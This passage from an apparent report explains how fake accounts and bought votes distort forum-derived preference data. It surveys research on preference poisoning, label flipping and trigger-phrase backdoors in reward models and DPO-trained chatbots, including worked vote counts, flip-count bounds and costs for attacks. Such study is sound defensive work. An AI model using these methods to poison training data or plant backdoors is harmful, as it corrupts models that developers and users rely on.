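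Scraping a website captures only what the site displays. Gambetti and Han's Yelp data included each reviewer's number of earlier reviews and photos, but not their devices, network addresses or payments. Where reviewer profiles are public, a developer could rebuild part of the graph, as Which? did by hand. Developers can't do this for votes in datasets such as SHP and WorldPM, which were built from vote totals and don't record who voted.

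## How false accounts and votes change a rating

A developer who has only vote totals can't tell a bought vote from an honest one. The effect of a bought vote depends partly on the rule that turns vote totals into preference pairs, how many accounts one person can open, and whether honest voters follow the false ones. Researchers who study reputation systems, such as seller ratings and film recommendations, worked on the last two factors long before language models could write a review.

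### What four votes can change

Suppose answer A to a question has 12 net votes and answer B has 9. Nobody has voted against either, and the questioner has accepted neither. Somebody then buys four upvotes for B, which bring it to 13. The result under each of the three rules described earlier is different:

| Rule | Label before | Label after four votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM | A preferred | B preferred |
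| SHP, if B is the later answer | no pair | B preferred |
| SHP, if B is the earlier answer | A preferred | no pair |
| Anthropic's StackExchange rule | A preferred | no pair |

Under WorldPM's rule, the third vote produces a tie and the fourth reverses the label. SHP's rule doesn't allow a reversal, because only the later answer can be the preferred one. Bought votes can create a false pair or delete a true one, while a reversal does both at once. But the timing condition does little to stop someone who writes the answer he wants to promote, since he can post it after its rival.

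Anthropic's rule is the hardest of the three to exploit here. Two bought votes would delete the pair, because both answers would then round to a score of 4. Reversing the label would take 13 bought votes, because B needs 22 votes to reach a score of 5.

The number of accounts can be smaller than the number of votes. On a site that lets every account vote down as well as up, two accounts could reverse the label under WorldPM's rule. Each would vote for B and against A, leaving B ahead 11 to 10.

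### What a minimum margin costs

A developer can make labels harder to fake by ignoring narrow leads. To get a label in favour of B, an attacker has to buy enough votes to cancel A's lead and then build up the required margin:

votes needed = A's lead + minimum margin

A leads by three votes, so under WorldPM's rule, which requires a margin of one vote, reversing the preference takes 3 + 1 = 4 false votes. A margin of five raises the number to 8, and a margin of eleven raises it to 14. But either larger margin would also remove the honest pair from the dataset even without an attack, because A's lead is too small.

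Requiring a vote margin of eleven would discard most of the StackExchange data. The WorldPM results give a developer who trusts the voters little reason to accept that loss, so the requirement is worthwhile only if someone is buying votes.

Requiring a minimum vote margin between paired answers could backfire on obscure subjects. If answers on a subject rarely get more than five votes, a margin of six would remove nearly all the honest pairs. Someone who bought a dozen votes for each of a few answers could then supply most of the remaining pairs.

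Stanford's suggestion of keeping only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score has a different weakness, which is that it protects busy discussions but does very little for quiet ones. B would need 24 votes to beat A's 12, so an attacker would have to buy 15. But if two comments have a score of 1 each, a single bought vote gives one of them twice the other's score.

A developer has reason to use a margin with Reddit's scores even if nobody cheats. According to Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Reddit's administrators said that its rankings were always accurate but that the displayed scores might not be. A one-point lead in scores copied from Reddit may therefore not be real.

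### One person with many accounts

All of these rules assume that each vote comes from a different person, which is hard to guarantee. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers owned by strangers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network may protect a file by keeping copies on several computers, but this fails if one computer is posing as all of them. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a network can't rule out such impostors except under unrealistic conditions.

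His argument covers the two things a network could do without an authority. One is to test newcomers itself, for example by making each one solve a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing. But if an attacker's computer is a hundred times as powerful as the weakest computer the network wants to admit, it can solve a hundred puzzles in the time allowed and obtain a hundred identities. If newcomers don't all have to take the test at the same moment, the attacker can also repeat it to obtain any number of identities.

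A network could also let existing members vouch for new ones. If three members are enough to approve a newcomer, three dishonest members can admit as many invented members as they like. Even a single attacker with a weak computer can exploit this system if members check newcomers at different times. In a network of 300 honest members, the attacker could present a different identity to each group of three and get 100 false identities accepted.

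A forum has a central operator, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But an operator who asks only for an email address cannot tell whether two accounts belong to one person. She can rely on checks made by others, such as a phone company or a bank, but the forum then depends on how well those checks work. Douceur noted that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would weaken systems that used addresses to tell computers apart. Strict checks also turn away honest people who want to stay anonymous.

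Douceur's result is about whether an attack is possible and does not address how much it costs. In practice, cost limits most attackers, as the trade in fake reviews shows. An account that requires a phone number is harder to get than one that requires only an email address, even if neither check can keep out a determined buyer.

Another approach is to accept that false accounts will get in and to count votes in a way that makes those accounts useless. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines which formulas achieve this. The computer scientist Traupman summarises the result as showing that any symmetric formula is vulnerable in theory. A formula is symmetric if its results depend only on the pattern of votes and not on which accounts cast them. A plain vote total is symmetric, and so is a formula that gives extra weight to voters who have received many votes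 themselves.

An attacker can exploit the elaborate formula by copying the whole community, creating a fake member for each real one and having the fake members vote for one another exactly as the real members do. The two groups then have identical structures, so a symmetric formula must give each fake member the same reputation as the real member it copies.

An asymmetric formula can resist fake accounts, known as sybils, by starting from particular accounts that somebody already trusts. A forum might start with its moderators, then give some weight to the people they trust, and so on. Fake accounts can praise one another, but they gain no weight until someone in the trusted group vouches for them. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric formulas resist sybils.

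The forum's operator could use such a formula, but a developer who has only vote totals cannot.

### Honest voters who follow a false vote

False votes can also influence the real people who see them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this on an unnamed news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments a single upvote or downvote, left others alone, and compared their later ratings.

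Assigning the votes at random was essential. In ordinary data, a comment with good early ratings may do well later simply because it is good, as Taylor (2013) explains in the *Science* paper on social influence bias. With random votes, the upvoted comments were on average no better than the others to begin with.

The experiment covered 101,281 comments. MIT News reports that when the researchers upvoted a comment, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to rate it favourably than if the researchers had left it alone. Upvoted comments finished with average ratings 25% higher. Downvoted comments attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Taylor writes that the votes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, and that at least part of the effect came from people changing their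 opinions.

In the earlier example, a 25% increase would take B from 9 votes to about 11, so one early vote might raise B's total by more than half as much as the four late ones. This estimate is rough because a few very popular comments can account for much of an average increase, and a typical comment may gain less. The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or information technology. The information technology result is mildly reassuring for datasets that rely on programming forums.

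Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014 and got different results for comments. They sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, voted on about two thirds of them at random, and recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own votes.

| Average final score, compared with no added vote | After one upvote | After one downvote |
|---|---|---|
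| Posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments | no significant change | 37% lower |

Reddit users seem to have followed downvotes on comments instead of correcting them. This matters for SHP, which consists of Reddit comments. An attacker who wanted to change which comment in a pair is preferred might do better to downvote one than to upvote the other. But the finding is not very reliable, because a few comments had such high scores that the averages are unstable, and the researchers' other statistical tests had conflicting results. Some indicated that upvoted comments ended with higher scores, and one indicated the same for downvoted comments.

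The two experiments found effects in different directions, but both suggest that a single vote can change how later visitors vote. Deleting a false vote may therefore not undo the damage, because the honest votes it attracted stay in the total. Those votes come from real people with ordinary accounts, so fraud detectors would have no basis for flagging them.

Although they were not testing Reddit's defences, Glenski and Weninger were certain that the site had counted all of the about 129,000 votes their scripts cast. They attributed this partly to the votes not favouring any subject or author. Reddit has had more than a decade to improve its defences, but somebody who spread bought votes over many subjects would also avoid the most obvious warning sign.

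### Fake stars on GitHub

The best evidence that people buy votes on a large scale outside shopping sites comes from GitHub. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched a public archive of activity on the site from July 2019 to December 2024. It found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars, roughly 1.8% of the 326 million in the archive, and 18,617 projects that appeared to have run fake-star campaigns. The number of suspected fake stars rose sharply in 2024.

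Their program, StarScout, looks for accounts that star a single project and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. For example, three accounts and three projects would match the second pattern if each project got stars from at least two of the accounts within 30 days. Because real people sometimes open an account, star one project and lose interest, StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. The researchers chose that number because sellers usually offer stars in batches of at least 50.

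Nobody knows for certain which GitHub stars are fake, but two checks support StarScout's results. It found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed. GitHub or the owners had also deleted up to 90% of the projects and accounts it flagged, about 16 times the rate among randomly chosen ones.

Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware. One of these posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars appeared to be fake. Many of the remaining projects offered AI or blockchain software, and their owners presumably wanted to look popular. Fake stars attracted some real attention for less than two months, but after that they were a liability.

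These findings matter most to AI developers who use stars to choose training code. BigCode tested a filter for SantaCoder that required at least five stars, and a batch of 50 is ten times that number. A developer who copied code from GitHub could have collected malware a week before GitHub removed it, though He and colleagues did not look for such cases.

StarScout would be less useful against someone who wanted to change preference pairs, because it needs 50 suspicious stars on one project, while four bought votes can reverse a forum label.

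### Attacks on recommender systems

The GitHub study counted false votes but did not measure how they affect a system that learns from them. Researchers have studied these effects in recommender systems since the early 2000s. They distinguish promotion attacks, which try to get an item recommended more often, from demotion attacks, which try to get it recommended less.

Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues give a small example in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. Alice has rated several books. To predict whether she will like a book by Eve, the system finds the reader whose ratings agree best with hers. This reader, whose correlation with Alice is 0.94, gave Eve's book two stars, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. Eve then opens three false accounts. One happens to match Alice's ratings perfectly and gives Eve's book five stars, so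 the system now predicts five stars and recommends the book.

The false account succeeds because of its filler ratings, which are the ratings it gives to other books. An account that rated only Eve's book would resemble nobody, and the system would ignore it. Attackers can choose filler ratings at random, but giving each book roughly its average rating works better because the account then resembles many real users.

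Two measures show how much an attack achieves:

prediction shift = average of (predicted rating after the attack − predicted rating before it)

hit ratio = users whose list of top recommendations includes the item / all users tested

An attacker usually cares more about getting an item shown to shoppers than about raising its predicted rating. Raising a prediction from two stars to three doesn't help a seller if shoppers see only the items predicted to get five.

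Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, simulated attacks using about a million ratings by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They added 25 to 100 false accounts and tried to promote or demote 22 films. They counted how many of the 22 films appeared in an average user's top 40, rather than using the hit ratio. They compared a user-based system, which works like the one in Alice's example, with an item-based system, which recommends films whose patterns of ratings are similar to those of films a person already likes. The table shows the effect of 100 false accounts that gave other films roughly average ratings.

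| | User-based system | Item-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion: change in predicted rating | +1.30 stars | +0.47 stars |
| Promotion: target films in the top 40 | from 0.57 to about 11.5 | from 0.24 to about 0.5 |
| Demotion: change in predicted rating | −0.96 stars | −0.36 stars |
| Demotion: target films in the top 40 | down 75% | down 71% |

A hundred false accounts is only about 1.3% of the number of real users. Even 25 raised the user-based system's predictions by about one star. Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40, which helps a seller promoting a new product.

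The attacks hardly affected the system's overall accuracy. Its average error on ordinary ratings rose by no more than 0.023 stars, because the false accounts distorted predictions for only 22 of 3,404 films. An operator who watched only the average error could easily miss the attacks. A developer who tests a reward model on a general benchmark could likewise miss false preferences about a subject that the benchmark barely covers.

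Item-based systems seemed much safer until researchers designed attacks for them. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues aimed an attack at fans of horror films. Their false accounts gave top ratings to the target film and to horror films such as *Alien*, *Psycho* and *Jaws*, and the lowest rating to everything else. The system then treated the target as similar to the horror films and recommended it to people who liked them. Williams and colleagues report that about ten such accounts, in a dataset of 943 users, raised item-based predictions for horror fans by 0.6 stars, though the average effect on all users was unremarkable. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) concluded that both user-based and item-based systems are highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrid systems may be more robust.

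These results come from simulations on real ratings, and the simulated attackers had some advantages. Lam and Riedl's false accounts rated every film on the site, a pattern the researchers admit any operator could spot. Lam and Riedl began the study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were promoting new films dishonestly. The researchers searched hard for evidence of this and found none.

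### How far the comparison with reward models goes

Forum votes have the same weaknesses that made these attacks possible. People can easily open extra accounts, and many answers get only a few votes. Answers on obscure subjects are probably vulnerable in the same way as new films, because they have few honest votes to offset even a few false ones.

The recommender systems in these experiments keep ratings for each film, so false ratings of one film directly change its predicted rating. A reward model calculates a score from an answer's text instead of storing one, so votes for one answer affect the model only through features that answer shares with others. If a company buys votes for an answer that praises its blender, the model might learn to favour the blender's name, polite answers, or long ones. It might also learn almost nothing if thousands of other pairs favour answers without those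 features.

Many unrelated campaigns could have a larger effect together than any of them has alone if they all use language models with a similar style. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 honest pairs in which only one of the two answers has this style, and voters prefer it exactly half the time. A thousand companies then each add ten false pairs in which only the winning answer, which promotes the company's product, has the style. None of the companies intends to favour the style, and one company's ten pairs make no noticeable difference to how often it wins. Together, they raise its wins from 50,000 to 60,000, while its losses stay at 50,000. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the Bradley–Terry model would fit a score gap of 0.18 in favour of the style, or a 55% chance of winning.

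The calculation assumes that a reward model would learn the machine's style as a separate feature. WorldPM provides some evidence for this, because its models learned to favour long answers early in training, which shows that a reward model can learn a broad feature of style from public votes. That it would also learn a machine's style from bought votes is an inference, and it depends on which answers the votes support. If companies bought votes for answers written by people, there might be no common style to learn. If both answers in a pair had the machine style, its effect would cancel out.

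Reward models may also be harder to repair than recommender systems. When MovieLens deletes a false account, it can recalculate its recommendations without that account's ratings, but a developer would have to retrain a reward model on corrected data.

However, a deliberate attacker has less reason to target a reward model than a recommender system. Eve can check within days whether the system recommends her book, but someone who buys forum votes to influence a future chatbot may wait a year without learning whether any developer used them. Most false votes in preference data therefore probably come from people who wanted to impress human readers and never thought about AI training.

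## What false preferences do to a reward model

The harm that false labels do to a reward model depends on which way they point as well as on how many there are.

### Errors that cancel and votes that add up

Suppose 75% of honest judges prefer answer A to answer B, and random errors then reverse a share e of the labels. The labels for A now come from judges who preferred A and escaped the errors, plus judges who preferred B and did not. If p is the true share who prefer A, then

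observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

When e is 0.1, the observed share falls from 75% to 70%, and the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. When e is 0.3, the share falls to 60% and the gap to 0.41. Random errors move every preference towards an even split, but A keeps the higher score as long as e is below 0.5.

Someone who controls a share e of the labels and always votes for B has a different effect. Only the remaining labels include any votes for A, so

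observed share for A = (1 − e)p

| False share of labels | Random reversals: share for A | Score gap | Every false label for B: share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 37.5% | −0.51 |

If 75% of honest judges prefer answer A, one-sided votes against it erase its lead when they make up a third of the labels. Narrower preferences take fewer such votes to reverse. If 40% of honest judges prefer an answer and a fraction e of the labels are one-sided votes for it, its share rises to 0.4 + 0.6e, and it wins once e exceeds one sixth. If 48% prefer it, a little under 4% of the labels is enough.

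Collecting more data helps only against random errors. When random errors reverse 30% of the labels, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10. Precision improves with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about six times as many to measure the smaller lead equally well. If one-sided votes grow in proportion to the dataset, they shift the result as far as before.

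The effect of false preferences depends on their share of the labels on the question at issue. For example, a dataset of 100,000 pairs might include 200 that compare an answer recommending a certain blender with one that doesn't. If honest judges preferred the recommendation in 80 of the 200 and the manufacturer added 41 false pairs favoring it, the recommendation would win by 121 to 120. The false pairs would make up 0.04% of the whole dataset but 17% of the pairs about the blender.

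### Random swaps in two reward models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how real reward models respond to random errors in their training labels. Wu used 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses, labeled by human annotators and released by Anthropic. Wu reversed the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu repeated every run three or five times and tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with unchanged labels.

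The reward signal, meaning the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Wu read these figures off a curve fitted to the five error rates. Under the formula for random errors, if a model matched the observed shares exactly, its average gap would halve by the time e reached 25%, or sooner if many preferences were lopsided. The smaller model fits this prediction, but the larger model's gap halved at a higher error rate than predicted. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the total error rates were higher than the swap rates.

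Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, hardly changed at low error rates. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at a 10% error rate, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to the level of guessing only at 50%, where it was 17.4 points below the clean model. This follows from the formula, because random errors shrink the gaps between scores without reversing their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

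The drop in accuracy understates how much the models changed. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may reflect differences between training runs.

Errors also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Even with 50% reversed, when the labels contained no information about quality, longer responses tended to score higher. WorldPM's models relied less on length as their data grew, and random errors may slow that decline by making the subtler reasons for people's choices harder to learn.

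Large errors can go unnoticed in practice too. Wu cites a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of GPT-4 scores. People found the bug months after the release by inspecting the data by hand. When users of the dataset recalculated the ratings correctly, a different response ranked first in nearly half of the examples.

#### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Wu then tested whether the corrupted reward models could still pick good responses. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and a model trained on the original labels graded the picks.

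With clean labels, choosing from larger sets raised the grade by 0.335 points. With half the labels reversed, larger sets brought no improvement, and the model's choices were no better than random. Yet the score this corrupted model gave its own choices kept rising as the sets grew. Any scoring method would produce that pattern, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, even when the numbers are meaningless. A developer who tracked only those scores would think the model's choices were steadily improving.

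The grader was one of the clean models, so the test measured agreement with clean training, not whether people would have liked the responses. Wu also did not train a chatbot with the corrupted reward models. That could do more damage, because a chatbot can find and exploit a reward model's mistakes during reinforcement learning.

#### Errors in close pairs

In another experiment, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the narrowest-gap pairs were reversed, compared with 23% after the widest-gap pairs were reversed and 20% after random errors.

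This matters for forum votes because the easiest labels to reverse are those that rest on a lead of one or two votes. A narrow vote lead can occur without a narrow score gap, since an excellent answer may have attracted only one more vote than a poor one. But where both occur, false votes would do disproportionate harm.

#### Fifty people and their swapped choices

Wu also tested whether annotators would recognise a reversed label if they saw it. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu then showed participants the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to explain the choice.

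Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. In 42 cases, participants wrote reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. For example, one participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the accuracy of a rival response that said Lucifer was a planet. In another 69 cases, participants raised no objection, but their reasons fitted their original choice.

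Asking annotators to confirm their past choices would therefore catch few altered records. The experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen. The second page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot than on a platform that keeps both in view. The participants' own choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which is a better sign of how uncertain the labels are.

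### Flips chosen to do damage

Preference poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false preferences to change a trained model. An attacker who wants a particular result would choose which labels to reverse, rather than reverse them at random. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who reverses the labels on pairs that resemble one target response, to raise or lower that response's score.

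They first used a dataset of about 30,000 pairs of chatbot answers, labelled by which answer was less harmful. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 pairs, gave a success rate of 100%, meaning that the target outscored the responses the researchers compared it with. The dataset contained many identical responses, so the reversed pairs, though few, could be a large share of those that taught the reward model about the target, as in the blender example.

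The effect carried over to a chatbot. After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on data with 1% of the labels reversed, the chatbot gave the target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. With 5% reversed, it did so 99% of the time. The researchers ran the language-model experiments only once because of their cost.

Another of their experiments used Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products. The researchers paired reviews, labelled the one with more stars as preferred, and tried to promote the review that a model trained on unaltered labels scored lowest. The attack succeeded 60% to 70% of the time when they reversed 1% of the labels, and every time when they reversed 5%. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, about 92%, barely changed. Against a simpler model, they had to reverse 10% of the labels for the attack to always work. On two of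 three simulated robot tasks, even reversing 10% worked only about half the time, so the share needed to make a reward model fail varies.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and deliberately chosen errors. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about whether a response was safe. They then found patterns inside a trained model that were associated with safety, used them to find the pairs that taught safe behaviour most strongly, and reversed the labels on those pairs. The table gives scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

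| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 0.5% chosen | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% chosen | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 510 chosen preference labels harmed safety more than flipping ten times as many at random. The random flips lowered the chat score by about five points, but the chosen flips left it intact, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the damage.

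Shi and colleagues did the most damage with pairs that carried a strong signal about safety, while Wu did the most with close pairs. The two results are compatible because Wu measured how the model ranked responses in general, and Shi and colleagues targeted one quality. The labels most useful to an attacker therefore depend on what the attacker wants to change.

Inserting new pairs can also teach a reward model preferences that the pairs don't contain. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) trained reward models on planted responses that mentioned a chosen entity, each paired with a response that annotators had rejected. The models then scored the planted responses above the ones annotators had preferred, although no training pair had compared the two. Bought votes for answers that praise a blender could affect the scores of other answers in the same way.

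### Chatbots trained on planted preferences

Most later experiments skip the reward model and use DPO. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset so that the preferred response to certain prompts mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They ended those prompts with a short trigger phrase, trained 22 models on the data, and measured how much more often each model mentioned the planted subject when the phrase appeared.

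The average increase ranged from under one percentage point to about 82. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The increase also varied widely by subject within a single model. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Starbucks 78 points more often but Tesla only 4. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost as if nobody had altered the data.

Fu and colleagues also varied the altered share from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. Their own equation for Llama-3-8B and Tesla suggests a more modest reading:

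| Altered share of pairs | Predicted rate of mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |

Each additional percentage point multiplies the rate by about four, but a rate that starts near zero stays small at first. In this case, the attack became noticeable only when the share reached several percent.

Ordinary users are unlikely to type an attacker's phrase, so a seller who buys votes would want the model's behaviour to change whenever someone asks about a subject. This may be harder to achieve. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tried to make chatbots express negative views whenever AI came up. They trained on preference data in which 10% of the pairs favoured such responses. Negative responses rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B, but only from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead planted examples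 for other models to imitate directly, their attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. One possible reason they give for the difference is that DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the preferred response.

Other experiments suggest that DPO is easier to attack than a separate reward model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed preferences on prompts containing a trigger phrase to teach models to comply with harmful requests. With DPO, reversing 2% of the pairs made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply every time the phrase appeared. When they reversed 5% of a reward model's pairs and then used reinforcement learning, the attack almost completely failed.

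It is easier to make a model repeat one answer than to change its general behaviour. Wu, Wang and colleagues reported a 93% success rate after reversing only 1% of pairs, but they promoted a single response and picked the pairs most similar to it. Sanderson and colleagues, whose attempt failed, picked pairs at random and tried to change the answers to a whole class of requests.

### How many flips an attack needs

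During training, each label pushes the model towards one response, with a strength equal to the probability the model currently gives to the other response being preferred. If the model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred, a label for A pushes towards A with a strength of 0.1, and a label for B pushes towards B with a strength of 0.9. These pushes are in opposite directions, so reversing the label from A to B changes the push by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The change is 1 whatever chance the model gives A, because the two strengths always add up to 1.

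*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that, in a simplified version of DPO that describes each response by a fixed list of features, flipping a preference label has the same effect whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who has the dataset can therefore calculate that effect in advance. A defender can do the same, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this to find high-impact pairs and remove them or reduce their weight.

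The proof also gives a minimum number of flips. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular model. The honest pairs pull away from that model with a combined strength g, and each flip can offset at most 2β of it, where β is the constant that sets the strength of DPO's drift penalty. The attacker therefore needs

flips ≥ g / (2β)

If g is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. He may need many more, because the flips must also push in the right direction, and for some targets no set of flips will work. When Yang and colleagues tried their methods on SHP pairs from Reddit, success depended heavily on how similar the effects of different flips were.

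Because g is a sum over the honest pairs, doubling a dataset with the same mix of pairs roughly doubles the minimum. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of inserted pairs an attacker needs also grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A larger dataset is therefore harder to corrupt as a whole, but it gives much less protection on a narrow subject if the additional pairs concern something else.

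Attacks could also succeed with smaller shares of false preferences than those used in published experiments. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method for calculating the fewest label flips needed to lead a reward model to a chosen target, and for reducing the number of flips in existing attacks.

### Why 1% of a dataset is not 1% of reviews

The shares of false labels in these experiments, mostly between 0.3% and 10%, are measured in the finished training set. They exclude false reviews and votes that a platform or developer has already filtered out.

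In many of the experiments, the researchers could also see the whole dataset before deciding which pairs to change, whereas someone who buys upvotes on a forum acts before the dataset exists and doesn't know which answers a developer will pair. But partial knowledge may be enough. When Wu, Wang and colleagues hid part of the data from the attacker in their robot and video-game tasks, success fell only slowly. A person who rates a live chatbot's answers has more control over the prompts than a forum voter does.

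The number of false votes can also differ from the number of changed labels, because false votes for an answer that is already winning change no labels under WorldPM's rule. Reversing a one-vote lead would cost S$10 at the price used earlier, so reversing 1% of WorldPM's 15 million labels would cost at least S$1.5 million. Reversing 90 one-vote leads, the number of flips that was enough in the safety dataset, would cost S$900.

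Most fake reviews are uncoordinated and concern many unrelated businesses. A fake review of a plumber has no direct effect on what a model learns about dentists. A poisoning experiment in which every false label serves one aim is closer to a single seller's campaign than to the fake reviews on a whole site. So a model trained on a site where 5% of reviews are fake would not necessarily show the same damage as a laboratory model trained on 5% false labels.

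### Errors that training tolerates

Reward models cope well with truly random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels that record how much better one response is than another, and replaced some of those labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, and 75.7% with half of them random. A random label still favours the right response about half the time, so randomising half the labels is roughly like reversing a quarter. When the random share rose from 25% to 50%, accuracy fell from 72% to 62% on reasoning but stayed at about 88% on safety.

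*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation of ordinary disagreement in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels favored the worse option. Results for models of different sizes still followed the trend found with perfect labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear, which agrees with the calculation that 30% errors require about six times as much data.

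*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the accuracy of models trained with DPO fell sharply as the share of reversed labels rose, while training methods designed for noisy labels held up better. In its experiments, the chance that a label was reversed depended on features of the pair, such as length. A model can learn such a pattern as if it were a preference. Synthetic ratings probably resemble these errors more than random ones, since people who buy ratings choose which products or answers to promote.

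### Whether later training repairs the damage

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether training on clean data removes the damage from earlier training on poor data. They used example answers to teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger phrase. With 2% of the refusals replaced, the models gave harmful responses to prompts containing the phrase more than 90% of the time. After further training on clean preference data, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, that rate fell to nearly zero at every model size they tried.

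The clean training had suppressed the behaviour without fully removing it. Among the larger models, reversing 5% of the reward model's pairs brought the harmful responses back, but had almost no effect on a model without the earlier poison. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs made the smallest model comply every time. In these cases, both attacks used the same phrase. When the phrases differed, the later one dominated and the earlier one had little or no effect, so leftover damage matters most when one attacker can reach both stages.

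A round of DPO on clean data between the two attacks also suppressed the behaviour so thoroughly that poisoning the reward model afterwards could not restore it.

Image generators show a similar pattern. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker. Further training with a clean reward model gradually weakened the association, but that training used many different prompts about jokers, the subject the researchers had poisoned. A developer who didn't know which subject an attacker had chosen might leave it out of the training prompts.

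Attacks on image generators succeeded up to 96.88% of the time when the false data entered during preference training. Duan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could amplify a small error in the reward model, because each update makes the generator more likely to produce what the reward model scores highly. Preference training usually comes late in a model's development, so there may be no later stage to correct the error.

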